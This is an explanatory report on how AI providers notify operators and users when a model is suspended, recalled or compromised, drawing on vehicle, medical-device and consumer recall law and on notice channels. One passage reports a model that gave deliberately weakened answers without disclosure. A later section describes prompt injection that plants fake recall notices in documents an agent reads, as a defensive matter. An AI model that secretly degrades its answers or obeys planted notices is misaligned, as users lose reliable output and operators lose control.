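The United States has no general law that requires an AI provider to tell users or operators that it has suspended or recalled a system or found it compromised. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to developers of the most powerful models, and the incident reports they require go to the state. SB 53 also exempts those reports from public records requests. Every state requires companies to notify people after certain thefts of personal information, but definitions and deadlines vary.

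Vehicle owners are much better protected. A manufacturer that decides a car has a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within five working days. Under 49 CFR Part 577, it then has 60 days to write to registered owners. The letter must describe the defect, the danger, the free remedy and how to complain to the regulator. If the repair isn't ready by then, the manufacturer must still send this letter on time and a second one later.

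These rules apply to software too. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because the checks that keep drivers attentive during automated steering were too weak. Tesla fixed the problem with an over-the-air update but still had to mail the letters. Anyone who leases out a car must forward the manufacturer's letter to the driver within ten days, but AI distributors and operators have no similar duty.

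In the United States, a medical device manufacturer must report a correction or removal to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 10 working days if it began the action to reduce a health risk (21 CFR Part 806). The FDA mostly relies on guidance for voluntary recalls when it comes to informing hospitals and patients, although it can order a company to notify health professionals. EU law is stricter and requires the manufacturer to alert users to a safety correction without delay through a field safety notice. That duty already covers AI software that qualifies as a medical device.

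### Closing a companion service

When a company closes an AI companion, a chatbot that people use for friendship or romance, users can lose years of conversations and a daily routine. Laws on companions have focused on other risks. New York's law on AI companions and California's SB 243 require reminders that the user is talking to a machine and procedures for responding to users who mention suicide, but neither requires notice before a service closes.

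In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and emotional interaction. A provider that takes such a service offline, or loses it to a technical fault, would have to handle the matter properly, for example by giving advance notice and making a public statement. The draft sets no fixed notice period, so a provider could comply with a week's warning. In the EU, the digital content directive may give users some warning of a major change, but it was not written with AI companions in mind.

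### A hiring tool withdrawn for bias

In this invented case, 300 employers use a German software firm's tool to rank job applications, and 100 of them bought it through a reseller. The tool runs on another company's hosted model. In December 2026 the German firm discovers that the tool has been ranking women lower than equally qualified men and switches it off.

Employers would notice quickly that the tool had stopped, but no AI law would yet require the firm to explain why. Whether they learned about the bias would depend on their contracts and the firm's honesty. The explanation matters more than the shutdown, because an employer who assumes a technical fault has no reason to reconsider applicants it has already rejected.

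Other EU laws would not help applicants much. GDPR Article 34 doesn't apply because bias in a ranking is not a personal data breach. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply because there is no attacker, and consumer product safety law doesn't apply because the tool is not a consumer product that could injure someone. An applicant whom the software rejected without any real human involvement can already use the GDPR to request information about how it reached the decision, but has to know enough to ask.

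If the firm instead launched the tool in 2028, when the postponed duties apply to hiring systems, it would have to inform the reseller and, where applicable, the employers. It would also have to tell the regulator, because discrimination endangers fundamental rights. If the bias amounted to a serious incident, here a breach of EU laws that protect those rights, the firm would have 15 days to report it. Under Article 73, the regulator would then have to inform the public bodies that enforce equality law, so those bodies could learn of the bias long before the affected women did.

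The 100 employers who bought through the reseller might still be told late or not at all, since the firm may not have their addresses and the reseller has no explicit duty to forward the message. Recruiters who used the rankings every day would depend on their employer to tell them.

Article 26(11) would require the employer to tell rejected applicants that a high-risk system had helped to decide on their applications. The employer would not have to contact them again when the firm withdrew the tool. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously harms them, but they must request it. A woman rejected in March who never hears about the withdrawal in July has no particular reason to ask for an explanation.

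The firm could also avoid these duties if the tool was on the market before 2 December 2027 and its design did not change significantly. Redesigning it to remove the bias might therefore bring it under the Act.

In the United States, the nearest match to Article 20 is in the AI law that Colorado enacted in 2024. As first written, it required developers to tell the attorney general and known deployers within 90 days of finding that a system had caused, or probably caused, discrimination. Lawmakers postponed the law in 2025 and took up a rewrite in 2026, so employers cannot rely on the original wording. New York City requires employers to notify candidates at least ten business days before using an automated hiring tool, and to publish a summary of a yearly bias audit. A rejected candidate could look up that summary, but the employer would not have to tell the candidate that it had stopped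 using the tool, or why.

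## Channels that carry a notice to people and to software

A notice has to reach a person or program that can act on it. Channels differ mainly in what the sender must already know about the recipient. Email works only if the sender has a current address, while a status page requires no information about the recipient but reaches only people who think to check it.

### Routes to people

The speeds below are rough estimates of how soon a notice becomes visible, which can be long before anyone reads it.

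| Channel | Whom it reaches | What the sender needs | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Account holders and subscribers | A current address | Minutes, or hours for a very large mailing |
| Text message | Account holders who gave a mobile number | The number, and often consent | Seconds to minutes |
| Phone call | One named person at a time | A number and staff to ring it | Minutes for the first call, days for thousands |
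| In-product banner | Anyone who opens the product | Control of the screen | At the next use |
| Administrator console | Staff who manage the operator's account | An account with the sender | At the next login |
| Status page | People and programs that check it | Nothing | Minutes |
| Reseller | The reseller's customers | A working contact at the reseller | Hours or days |
| Press and social media | The public, or whoever follows the sender | Nothing | Minutes to hours |
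| Regulator's register | Officials, journalists and buyers who search it | A report to the regulator | Days or weeks |

Email suits hosted AI well because providers usually ask for an address when someone opens an account. The European Commission's *Behavioural study on strategies to improve the effectiveness of product recalls* (2021) includes an interview with a British electronics maker that can contact almost every customer affected by a recall, because it ships by courier and keeps the delivery details. A model provider is in a similar position with its direct customers. But a business account's address may belong to a developer who has since left, or to an accounts department that doesn't know which products use the model. Junk filters catch some messages, and others look like marketing.

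People tend to see text messages quickly, but a text has room for little more than one instruction and a link. Many people distrust links from unknown numbers. Phone companies also give old numbers to new customers, so a text can reach the wrong person.

A phone call lets the sender check on the spot that the recipient has understood, but it takes a lot of staff time. If 20 callers each spend ten minutes per operator, they can call 120 operators an hour and need almost 42 hours to call 5,000. Calls make sense for critical operators, such as hospitals, on a short list that the provider drew up beforehand.

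A banner inside the product needs no contact data, so it can reach someone who uses a chatbot without an account. A provider can put a banner in its own app but not in one that an operator built, because the operator controls that screen. Software that calls a model through an API has no screen. Banners also miss people who have stopped using the product. That hardly matters for a suspension, but after a data theft, former users still need to know that an attacker has their conversations.

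Administrators see console messages only when they sign in, and a cloud customer's software can run for months without anyone doing so.

Companies built status pages for temporary faults, which is partly why the June suspension looked like a temporary fault. Independent monitors can help. During the suspension, AI Pulse's *Claude Fable 5 Status* page reported test results every five minutes, through Anthropic's API and through OpenRouter, a reseller. An operator can run the same kind of test to detect that a model is unavailable even if nobody announces it. The test alone won't show why the model is unavailable or whether it will return.

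The press reaches the most people. In a 2019 European Commission survey, 80% of consumers named traditional media as a place where they see or hear about recalls, and 54% named online media. But most people who hear such news don't own the product, and with AI, those affected may not realise it. For example, if an insurer's assistant runs on a suspended model under another name, its customers won't know that a headline about the model concerns them.

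A company's own social media accounts reach fewer people. In comments to the US product safety regulator, Consumer Federation of America (2018) and five other groups argued that buyers, especially busy parents, are unlikely to follow a manufacturer just in case it announces a recall. Developers probably follow AI providers more closely than parents follow crib makers, but people who use the developers' products have no reason to follow the provider.

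A regulator's register is the slowest channel but lasts the longest, so it can help someone who buys a system second-hand or takes over its management years later. Of 55 recall campaigns that the Commission's researchers examined, regulators published notices for 23, while 46 used the manufacturer's or seller's website. The AI Act provides for an EU database of high-risk systems, where providers must record whether a system is still on the market or has been recalled. A database entry doesn't alert anyone, so operators would have to check it themselves.

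### Where a notice stops

In the example of the city that uses AI to sort housing applications, the provider sells its model through a cloud company, a software firm builds the tool, and a case officer at the city uses it. Suppose the provider suspends the model because it has been misreading applicants' incomes.

1. The provider emails the cloud company, its direct customer, and posts a public statement.
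2. The cloud company emails its account holders and puts a message in its console. The software firm is one of thousands of recipients.
3. The software firm knows that its housing tool calls this model. It is the last organisation in the chain that can connect the model's name with the tool, because the city bought a housing tool and may never have heard of the model.
4. The firm's contact at the city is a manager in IT or procurement. To reach the case officer directly, the firm would need to put a banner in the tool.
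5. The city has the applicants' addresses, but will write to them only if someone there understands that past rankings may be wrong.

The notice is most likely to stop at the software firm. The firm can restore its service in minutes by switching the tool to another model, and then has little commercial reason to tell the city. The provider can't force the firm to pass the notice on, but it can make that easier by supplying a paragraph written for the firm's customers, and it can ask resellers to confirm that they have forwarded the message.

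A notice can also lose information when a reseller passes it on. Anthropic's error message in June named a replacement and linked to the company's statement. LLM Gateway, which resold the model, sent its customers' software an error that included neither. LLM Gateway's separate announcement suggested Opus 4.8 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet and said customers could switch to either without changing the rest of the request. But Anthropic had retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its own API in February 2026, so customers who chose it may have got another error.

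### What direct contact adds

The best experimental evidence comes from the European Commission's recall study, which 10,013 people in ten EU countries took part in online in September and October 2020. Each answered questions about a product they were supposed to own: a car, a toy, a fleece sweater, a washing machine or an office chair. Meanwhile, the screen showed either a pop-up email or a generic banner advertisement about a recall. People who clicked saw the full notice, framed as a personal email or a general announcement, and chose whether to go on with the recall.

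| | Direct email | Generic banner |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the first prompt | 25% | 17% |
| Went on with the recall, of those who clicked | 72% | 31% |
| Went on with the recall, of everyone | 18% | 5% |

The last row multiplies the first two, assuming that each person saw the same type of notice at both stages. On that assumption, direct contact worked about 3.4 times as well as a general notice. Most of the difference arose after the click. A German participant in one of the study's focus groups gave a plausible reason. The general notice was about a coffee maker that looked like theirs, while the personal one was clearly about their own.

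The experiment probably overstates how well email works, because every simulated email appeared in front of its recipient and none went to a junk folder or an old address. The 72% and 31% figures also compare people who had already chosen to click, and those two groups may differ in other ways. Going on with the recall did not include returning the product, which came in a later stage.

The executive summary of the European Commission's *Behavioural study on strategies to maximise the effectiveness of product recalls* (2021) estimates that using direct contact instead of general advertising could have saved €73 million in injury costs across the EU in 2019. That figure is very rough because the model assumes that the chance of a recalled product injuring someone is anywhere between 0.01% and 1%.

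#### The 6% and 50% figures

Companies that sell recall services cite a more dramatic comparison. Registria (2018), which helps brands register their buyers, reports on its website that consumers had 6% of recalled products repaired, replaced or refunded after a press release alone, and 50% after direct contact by mail, phone or email. It credits the figures to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household products.

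The figures do come from CPSC. Carol Cave, then deputy director of its compliance office, presented them at a workshop in July 2017, and her talk is in CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts* (2018). Her staff had analysed 865 closed cases from fiscal years 2013 to 2016. The 50% applies to "recall alerts", which CPSC allows only if the company can contact all or virtually all of the buyers directly. The 6% applies to recalls with a press release, which companies use when they lack contact details for most buyers. Registria's phrase "press release alone" goes further than CPSC's wording, because some of those companies may well have written to the buyers they did know.

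Nobody assigned recalls to the two groups at random. A company that can contact every buyer has usually sold something expensive, or sold it online or by subscription, and those buyers might have responded well to any notice. One workshop participant described a recall of $8,000 bicycle frames in which the maker had the names of all 425 buyers. Cheap toys bought with cash are at the other extreme. In CPSC's data, consumers corrected 4% of products costing under $20 and about 32% of those costing $10,000 or more, so price alone could account for a good part of the gap.

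The counts are also unreliable. Nancy Cowles of Kids In Danger, a consumer group, pointed out that recalls with poor results tend to stay open, so an analysis of closed cases leaves them out. CPSC also counted requests for repair kits without knowing whether anyone installed them. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found in *Actions Needed to Improve Processes for Addressing Product Defect Cases* (2020) that only 61% of recalling companies had filed their monthly progress reports more than three quarters of the time. The report adds that the correction rate misses cheap products that people throw away after hearing of a recall.

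CPSC's staff nevertheless strongly favored direct contact. Williams (2018), in *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report*, calls direct notice recalls "the most effective recalls". Direct notice is very likely more effective, but the eightfold difference is too large to attribute to the channel alone.

An older CPSC report allows a rough check. CPSC's *Recall Notification Technology* (2012) describes what happened after 1993, when US manufacturers had to start enclosing a postage-paid registration card with every child car seat. Registration rose from 3% of seats to an average of 27%, and the repair rate of recalled seats rose from 13.8% to 21.5%. Suppose that registered owners repair at a constant rate *r*, that unregistered owners repair at a constant rate *u*, and that nothing else changed:

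0.03*r* + 0.97*u* = 13.8%

0.27*r* + 0.73*u* = 21.5%

Solving the two equations gives *r* ≈ 45% and *u* ≈ 13%, a ratio of about 3.5. That is close to the ratio in the European experiment, but the agreement could be luck, since the calculation rests on two data points and other things surely changed.

Many people don't act on a notice even when the sender has complete contact data. US carmakers must write to registered owners, yet *Regulating Product Recall Compliance in the Digital Age* (Pagiavlas, Kalaignanam and colleagues, 2021) cites the vehicle safety regulator's estimate that 40% of recalled vehicles on the road remain unrepaired.

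Public notices still have some effect. In the 2012 report, which covers 32 recalls of cribs and strollers, manufacturers sent letters to buyers of only about 7% of the products and phoned buyers of about 5%. Fifteen of the companies reported no direct contact with buyers, yet received more than 450,000 consumer inquiries. Direct contact can also reach the wrong person, because families hand down or resell an estimated 37% of cribs.

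The finding that applies best to AI is that direct notices reach only the customers whose contact details the sender has. The provider of a hosted model has an address for nearly every direct customer, so it can notify almost all of them directly, whereas the crib makers could do this for only a few. This advantage doesn't extend to people who use the model through a reseller or operator. The effort of complying is less comparable. A car repair takes a driver an afternoon, but changing models may take an operator weeks of testing, so operators might respond to a direct notice less readily than car owners do.

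### Notices that software reads

Software can pick up a notice at any hour, and it is often the first to be affected. Planned retirements are the easiest case. Every response from a web service comes with headers, which are short lines of data that accompany the content. Two published specifications define headers for services that are on their way out. Dalal and Wilde, in *The Deprecation HTTP Response Header Field* (RFC 9745, March 2025), cover the date from which a provider advises against using a resource. Wilde (2019), in *The Sunset HTTP Header Field* (RFC 8594), covers the date after which the resource will probably stop responding. A service that discourages use from 1 January 2027 and closes at the end of June would send:

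```
Deprecation: @1798761600
Sunset: Wed, 30 Jun 2027 23:59:59 GMT
```

The first date is written as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, and the second is in ordinary form. A program can read both and open a ticket for its maintainers months ahead.

The headers don't suit AI models well, because each applies to a web address. Many AI services take requests for all their models at one address, with the model's name inside the request. A Sunset header there could look like a warning that the whole service is closing.

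Oracle's *Get notified about model retirement dates in OCI Generative AI* (2025) describes notices for both software and people. Once Oracle has deprecated a model, each response to a request for that model includes a model-retirement-info header with the retirement date. Programs can also look up the dates through Oracle's API. For people, Oracle displays warnings in its console and sends announcements to subscribers. Customers who rent dedicated computers for a model get the announcements 90, 60, 30 and 7 days before retirement, and those who pay per request get them 14 and 7 days before.

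Oracle's header is useful only to customers whose programs check for it, and a program written for it will not detect another provider's header. Common standards such as the Sunset header were meant to solve that, but few companies seem to use them. API Evangelist, a site that catalogues web services, found only six providers that declare the Sunset header in their published specifications, though others may send it without declaring it.

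#### Error codes

A response header can't give advance warning of an emergency suspension, because nobody knows the date beforehand, so the notice has to come in the error. Neither the 404 that Anthropic used in June nor LLM Gateway's 410 fitted a temporary suspension under a government order. Code 451, which means that the server is refusing access because of a legal demand, would have suited it better. For other temporary suspensions, the server can return 503, which means that the service is unavailable for now, and include a time to try again. The choice matters because programs often use the code alone to decide whether to retry, stop or alert a person. No code means "suspended because its answers were unreliable", so the provider also needs to put the reason in a fixed, machine-readable field in the body of the error.

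#### Security advisories

The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a standard from the industry body OASIS, defines a structured file format for security advisories. Each file lists the affected products and versions, whether each is affected, fixed or under investigation, and what to do. An operator's software can download new files every hour, compare them with a list of the products the operator runs, and raise an alarm only when there is a match. CSAF is an obvious candidate where the Cyber Resilience Act calls for machine-readable notices.

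Matching also reduces irrelevant alerts. A public authority outside the EU told the European Commission's researchers that people who sign up for recall alerts can get so many that they ignore them all.

The comparison works only if the operator's list includes its AI models. Many organisations keep inventories of servers and software libraries but have no record that a customer-support tool calls a particular model. CSAF also suits notices about vulnerabilities and security incidents better than notices issued for other reasons. A provider could use a general informational advisory to announce a suspension caused by bias or an export order, but a scanner set to look for vulnerabilities might skip it.

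### One request to a suspended model

In this invented example, a travel insurer uses a hosted model to summarise medical claims. On Monday evening the provider suspends the model because it has been misreading dates in scanned documents. On Tuesday morning a claims handler opens a new claim, and the insurer's software sends the usual request.

| | Clear error | Vague error | Automatic fallback |
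|---|---|---|---|
| What comes back | Model suspended since Monday 20:00 UTC for misreading dates; a tested replacement; a link to instructions | "Something went wrong. Please try again." | A normal summary from another model |
| What the software does | Stops and logs the reason | Tries again, perhaps hundreds of times | Carries on |
| What the insurer's engineers learn | The cause, and that past summaries need checking | That something is broken, possibly in their own code | Nothing, unless they compare model names |
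| What the claims handler sees | A request to assess the claim by hand | An error or an endless wait | An ordinary summary |

The vague error wastes a morning, but at least it makes people look for a cause. The fallback does the most harm because claims keep moving and nobody learns that Monday's summaries may contain wrong dates, which may have led the insurer to reject valid claims.

An operator with urgent work may badly need a fallback, and can use one while still giving notice. The insurer could let the second model write the summary while the screen shows that the usual model is suspended and the engineers get an alert with the reason. The insurer's software needs the clear error to do this. If the provider or a reseller switches models before the software receives any error, the insurer can't show that the usual model is suspended.

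#### How a program can detect a switch

Claude's API has an automatic fallback for refusals, but not for suspensions. When a safety filter declines a request, the API can send it to another Claude model. In the current version, developers can set the fallback to "default", and the API then picks the model Anthropic recommends for that kind of refusal.

Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* explains that the response contains a "fallback" marker at each point where the model changed. But if an earlier turn in a conversation fell back, the API may send later turns straight to the second model, and those responses have no marker. If the third answer in a ten-answer conversation fell back and the next seven went straight to the second model, a program that counts markers would find one changed answer instead of eight. It is safer to record the model named in every response and compare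 it with the one requested. The sample code in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* prints that name and checks whether the second model also refused.

The behaviour also depends on where the operator bought access. *Fallbacks*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's test software, says that the software ignores the setting and issues a warning when the model is accessed through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Two operators with identical settings could therefore get different results, one an answer from a different model and the other a refusal.

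According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, the API publishes a list of permitted fallback models for each model, so operators can test their prompts on all of them before they need one. A similar list for suspensions would be just as useful.

#### Changes that nobody can detect

Some changes to a system are not visible in its responses. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, describes an example from the day the model launched. When Fable 5's safeguards blocked a request about cybersecurity or biology, users saw a notice that a less powerful model would take over. But when users asked about cutting-edge AI development, Fable 5 gave them deliberately weakened answers without telling them.

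Anthropic had disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, a safety document. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic and argued that they would avoid helping the people most willing to break its terms. Secrecy makes a restriction harder to evade, but researchers and developers complained within hours, and the next day the company apologised and said it would make the limits visible.

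The case involved weakened answers from one model and no suspension, but users had the same problem as with a hidden fallback, because they could not tell a poor answer from a restricted one. It also shows a weakness of documentation as a channel. A notice on one page of a 319-page document is public, but it reaches users only if someone else finds it and tells them.

Users don't need a message every time an operator changes models, because many changes make no difference to them and most would learn to ignore the messages. It is reasonable for the provider to always inform the operator, in a form that software can log, and for the operator to inform users when the change affects how far they can rely on an answer. For example, a claims handler needs to know about changes that probably don't matter to someone asking for a dinner recipe.

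### An agent in the middle of a task

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, such as reading files, changing data and sending messages, with little supervision. Suppose an agent has moved 18,000 of a company's 40,000 customer records to a new database when the provider suspends its model. Without the model, the agent can't decide what to do. What happens next depends on the ordinary program around it, which sends each step to the model and now gets an error.

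The agent should stop before its next change, save a list of completed steps, and leave both databases intact. It should alert the person who started the task and whoever maintains the agent. Restarting from the beginning is risky because the agent might send customers the same email twice. If the task runs at night, the alert needs to go where someone will see it, such as the company's on-call phone.

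Another model could take over, but it would inherit the first model's notes and half-finished work. Whether that work can be trusted, like any past output, depends on why the provider suspended the model. If the reason was errors or tampering, someone should review the work before any model continues. The program can choose correctly between switching models and waiting for review only if the error message includes the reason for the suspension.

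When an agent's own model still works but a tool it uses, or another agent it has delegated work to, depends on the suspended model, the agent itself receives the notice. It should report the failure to whoever gave it the task and not quietly find a substitute, which may send the operator's data to a company the operator never approved. If another agent gave it the task, that agent has to pass the report up until it reaches a person.

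The operator should decide whether to contact customers or the public. An agent should also be wary of the source of any notice it reads. An error from the provider's API is good evidence that a model is suspended, but a web page or email could come from anyone who wants the agent to stop or switch models.

### Downloaded weights

A provider sends headers and error codes in its replies to requests, so they don't reach an operator that runs a downloaded model on its own computers and sends the provider no requests.

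The most visible place for a notice is the model card, the documentation page that accompanies a model's files on a hosting site. A warning at the top reaches people who are about to download the model or who return to the page, but most existing users have no reason to return. A developer that withdraws a model does better to delete the files and leave the page up with the warning, because taking down the page removes the warning as well.

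A takedown can act as a notice to software. An operator's system that fetches the files from the hosting site whenever it starts will fail at its next start, and someone will investigate. Careful engineers often save their own copy to avoid depending on an outside site, though, and a system using that copy will keep running without alerting the operator.

Nobody has a full list of everyone who has a copy of a downloadable model. Hosting sites count downloads but don't identify the people behind them, and one download can supply a thousand computers. On Hugging Face, developers can require people to share a username and email address before they get the files. This gives the developer a list for direct notice, though users give up some privacy and convenience. The list covers only people who downloaded from the original page, not anyone who got a copy from them.

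The makers of derived models are easier to find. People who publish a retrained or compressed version often name the original on its page, so a developer can search for these versions and write to their makers. The flagged classifier of emotional tone described earlier had 24 such versions. Each maker then has the same difficulty finding the people who downloaded its version.

A structured security advisory can include a model file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, so that operators who scan their systems can find the file even if someone has renamed it. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so the scanner will miss every copy that someone has compressed or trained further. An operator can trace those copies only if whoever made them recorded which model they started from.

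## Backup channels and proof that a notice is real

No channel reaches everybody, so a provider with an urgent notice usually has to use several. A backup channel helps only if it still works when the others fail. A text message can reach someone whose email went to the junk folder, but if the provider sends both through one service, an outage there stops both. Criminals also imitate notices on most of these channels, so recipients need a way to check that a notice is real.

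### What each extra channel adds

Suppose channel 1 reaches a given operator with probability *p₁*, channel 2 with probability *p₂* and so on, and that the channels fail independently. The operator hears nothing only if every channel misses, so:

chance of reaching the operator = 1 − (1 − *p₁*) × (1 − *p₂*) × … × (1 − *pₙ*)

Suppose email reaches 50% of operators, text messages 40% and a console message 30%. If the channels fail independently, all three miss an operator with probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, so 79% of operators get the notice through at least one channel.

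If staff need the same login system to send any of the three, and that system is down 30% of the time when a notice has to go out, the figure falls to 0.7 × 0.79 ≈ 0.55. That failure rate would be terrible on ordinary days, but notices go out when something has already gone wrong, and the login system may be part of the problem.

A fourth channel that reaches 30% of operators would raise the total from 55% to 60% if it needed the same login system, and to 69% if it didn't. The total can't exceed 70% while every channel depends on that system, however many the provider adds.

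A backup channel helps less if it misses the same people as the first. Two channels that each reach half of a group will together reach 75% of it if they are independent, but only 50% if they reach the same half. For example, email and text messages both miss an operator that bought through a reseller, so asking the reseller to pass on the notice extends its reach more than sending direct customers a third message.

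### When a service and its status page fail together

At 07:58 UTC on 14 August 2026, Anthropic reported that people were having trouble reaching its status page because of an invalid certificate, the file that proves to a browser that a site is what it claims to be. Browsers show a warning when a certificate is invalid, and programs that check the page automatically often refuse to connect. Anthropic posted the report on the status page itself, where the people affected were least likely to see it, and marked the problem as resolved at 10:53.

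It seems to have caused little harm, because Anthropic listed no service fault during those three hours. One fault had ended about seven hours before the report, and another began about nine hours after the repair.

A status page is most useful during a fault in the main service, and several companies have lost both at once. On 28 February 2017 an engineer at AWS mistyped a command and removed too many servers from S3, its storage service. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), the tool for updating the status dashboard also depended on S3, so for two hours staff could not change the status of individual services. They used Twitter and a banner on the dashboard instead. AWS later spread the tool across several regions.

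Google had a similar problem in June 2025. According to its incident report, which its customer Ventrata copied onto its own status page, the first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began because the outage had also taken down the status system. GitLab's *Incident Review* describes how the outage affected an operator. Google's console, the usual way to open a support case, wasn't working, so GitLab's staff turned to Slack and email. Google took about 20 minutes to acknowledge the problem. GitLab's handbook was also offline, which is a good reason for operators to keep emergency instructions somewhere else.

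Hosting the status page elsewhere reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. On 18 November 2025 a faulty file brought down much of the network of Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, writes that the status page had no dependencies on Cloudflare's systems but failed anyway. He calls this a coincidence but gives no cause. A rush of worried visitors could overload a separately hosted page, so the two failures may have been linked. Together they led some of Cloudflare's engineers to wrongly suspect an attack.

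Two of the other routes also failed. Most customers could not log in to Cloudflare's dashboard, and Daring Fireball's *Cloudflare Suffered Hours Long Outage* (2025) notes that Downdetector went down.

A provider can look for such links in advance by listing what each channel needs to work, such as its host, domain name, mailing service and staff login. Any item that every channel needs is a single point of failure. After a break-in, the provider also needs an out-of-band channel, one that does not depend on the affected systems or accounts, because an attacker who controls the email system may leave it running and use it.

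### Why recipients doubt a notice

Fake notices about AI accounts are already common. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes emails to people at more than 2,000 organisations, mostly in the United States, claiming that the recipient's Claude account had broken the rules and needed immediate action. The sender appeared as "Anthropic Teams" or "Anthropic PBC". *A fake ChatGPT billing email is after your OpenAI password* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a message that billed the recipient $23.80 and threatened suspension. Its link went through a Google address, so hovering over it did not reveal that it led to a copy of OpenAI's login page.

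Criminals send fake recall notices too. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warns of texts that claim an Amazon purchase has failed an inspection or been recalled and offer a refund through a link, with no need to return the item. *Amazon warns that product recall text message is definitely a scam* (Kantra, 2026) reports that the texts were spreading again that summer.

A genuine notice can look much like a fake one. In August 2026 Anthropic emailed users whose login sessions malware had stolen. Help Net Security's *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (2026) reports that the company had signed these users out and removed their saved payment methods. The email told them to set new passwords and, if they wanted to continue, add a payment method again. A careful person might well delete such a message. Users posted screenshots of it on social media, which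 let others compare the wording but also gave criminals a template. Help Net Security advised readers to expect fake versions.

### What each proof fails to stop

Mail systems automatically check whether an email comes from the domain it names. The check doesn't cover the display name, which many people read and which the fake Anthropic emails imitated. It also passes anything an attacker sends from inside the provider's real mail system.

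A digital signature can show that a notice is real even after a break-in. The provider uses a secret key to compute a code from the notice, and anyone can verify the code with the matching public key. The check fails if even one word of the notice has changed. If the provider keeps the secret key on a device outside its network, an attacker who controls its email and website still can't sign a false notice.

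Recipients of a signed notice must already have the correct public key, because an attacker who controls the website could post a different one. An attacker could also resend an old, genuine notice, so the signed text needs a date and a serial number. Few people will check a signature by hand, so signing suits notices that software reads, such as the security advisories that an operator's systems download.

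A fixed page that lists every genuine notice is simpler for people. The FTC similarly advises people to ignore the link in a message and go to the company through an address or app they already know. NewsChannel 5's *Consumer Reports experts warn about potential text message scams* describes a shopper who got a recall text, looked up the order number in Amazon's app and learned there was no recall.

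Checking a notice against the provider's web page works only if the page lists every notice. If the provider emails 500 affected customers but doesn't list the notice, anyone who checks will conclude that the real email is fake. The check also fails if the page is offline or an attacker controls the site.

The right web address doesn't always prove that a notice is real. In July 2026 a paid search advertisement led people looking for the Claude desktop app to claude.ai, Anthropic's real domain, where attackers had built a copy of the download page using a feature that lets users publish pages. The security firm Huntress counted at least 29 organisations hit in two days, according to Notebookcheck. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Abuse Google Ads and Claude.ai Chat Feature to Trick macOS Users* (2026) had reported a similar trick with shared chats in May. A provider should therefore keep its notices on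 a domain where the public cannot publish anything.

A provider and an important operator can exchange names and phone numbers when they sign the contract. Someone who receives a suspicious notice then calls the agreed number, not the one in the message. This stops most forgeries by outsiders, but it doesn't scale to millions of users, and contact details go out of date.

Another company or a regulator can also confirm a notice, because an attacker inside the provider's systems probably doesn't control theirs. In June 2026, customers who doubted Anthropic's announcement could see that AWS had published its own. A reseller that only forwards what it received adds no proof, since it would forward a forgery too. A regulator may know nothing about the matter, especially in the first hours.

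One message should be enough to raise the alarm, and the operator should then look up the confirmation. Requiring two messages before acting would be a mistake, because with the invented figures above, 70% of operators get an email or a text, but only 20% get both (0.5 × 0.4).

The proof an operator needs should also depend on what the notice asks for. Pausing a tool for ten minutes while someone phones the provider does little harm if the notice is fake. Typing in a password, deleting data or installing a "repaired" model can do lasting damage, so an operator should never do those things based on the message alone.

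### Shutdown messages in what an AI agent reads

Attackers sometimes plant text addressed to AI agents in the web pages, emails and documents the agents read, a technique called prompt injection. An attacker could write in a supplier's invoice that the agent's model has been recalled and that it must stop work or send its files to a replacement service. If agents obeyed such notices, a thief could use one to switch off an agent that was watching for fraud.

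The agent also can do little to check the claim by reading more carefully. A forged notice can copy a real one word for word, and a link in it can lead to a page the forger wrote. The agent should treat the message as information about the document, report it to the person responsible and leave its own instructions unchanged.

A genuine shutdown notice should arrive by a route that the content the model reads can't tamper with. The simplest route is the program that runs the agent, which already receives the provider's errors if the model is hosted. For a downloaded model, the operator's software can fetch signed advisories on a schedule and check the signatures with ordinary code before the model sees anything. The operator can then end the process or withdraw the agent's passwords, whether or not the agent believes the notice.

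Operators can also make permission expire. For example, the program that runs an agent might have to collect a new permit every hour and stop the agent if none arrives. To halt its agents, the operator stops issuing permits. Even if every notice is lost, any agent whose program follows the rule stops within an hour. But if the permit service fails, every agent stops, including harmless ones, so this method probably suits an agent that moves money better than one that sorts holiday photographs.

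### Who confirms, and when someone telephones

A provider can't tell from a sent message whether anyone read it. On 18 September 2025, a fault at the Australian phone company Optus blocked more than 600 emergency calls. BBC's *Telecoms company sent emails to wrong addresses during deadly outage* links the outage to three deaths. Optus emailed the government's communications department at 2:45pm and again seven minutes later, but used an address that the department had replaced a week before. The emails went unread for over a day, and officials learned of the outage from the industry regulator the next afternoon.

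Optus had the new, correct address. iTnews' *Optus used wrong email address to inform gov of Triple Zero outage* reports that Optus had sent 272 notifications to it. Perhaps the address used for the urgent message came from a separate list that nobody had updated, but the hearing did not settle this.

That afternoon Optus also misspelled an address at Telstra, another phone company. According to ChannelNews' *Optus Repeats Email Blunder in Triple Zero Outage Alert*, Optus sent the email at 3:17pm, found the mistake when it phoned Telstra, and resent the message at 3:26pm, so the call kept the delay to nine minutes.

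The government emails also reached a member of the minister's staff, who did not pass them to the department, according to AAP's *Optus sent triple zero outage email to wrong address*. Minor outage notices arrive regularly, and this one gave no reason for alarm because Optus had written that the fault was fixed and had affected 10 calls. Recipients cannot know to escalate a problem that the sender has understated, so a provider that discovers a problem is much larger than it said should repeat the whole notification process, including the confirmations.

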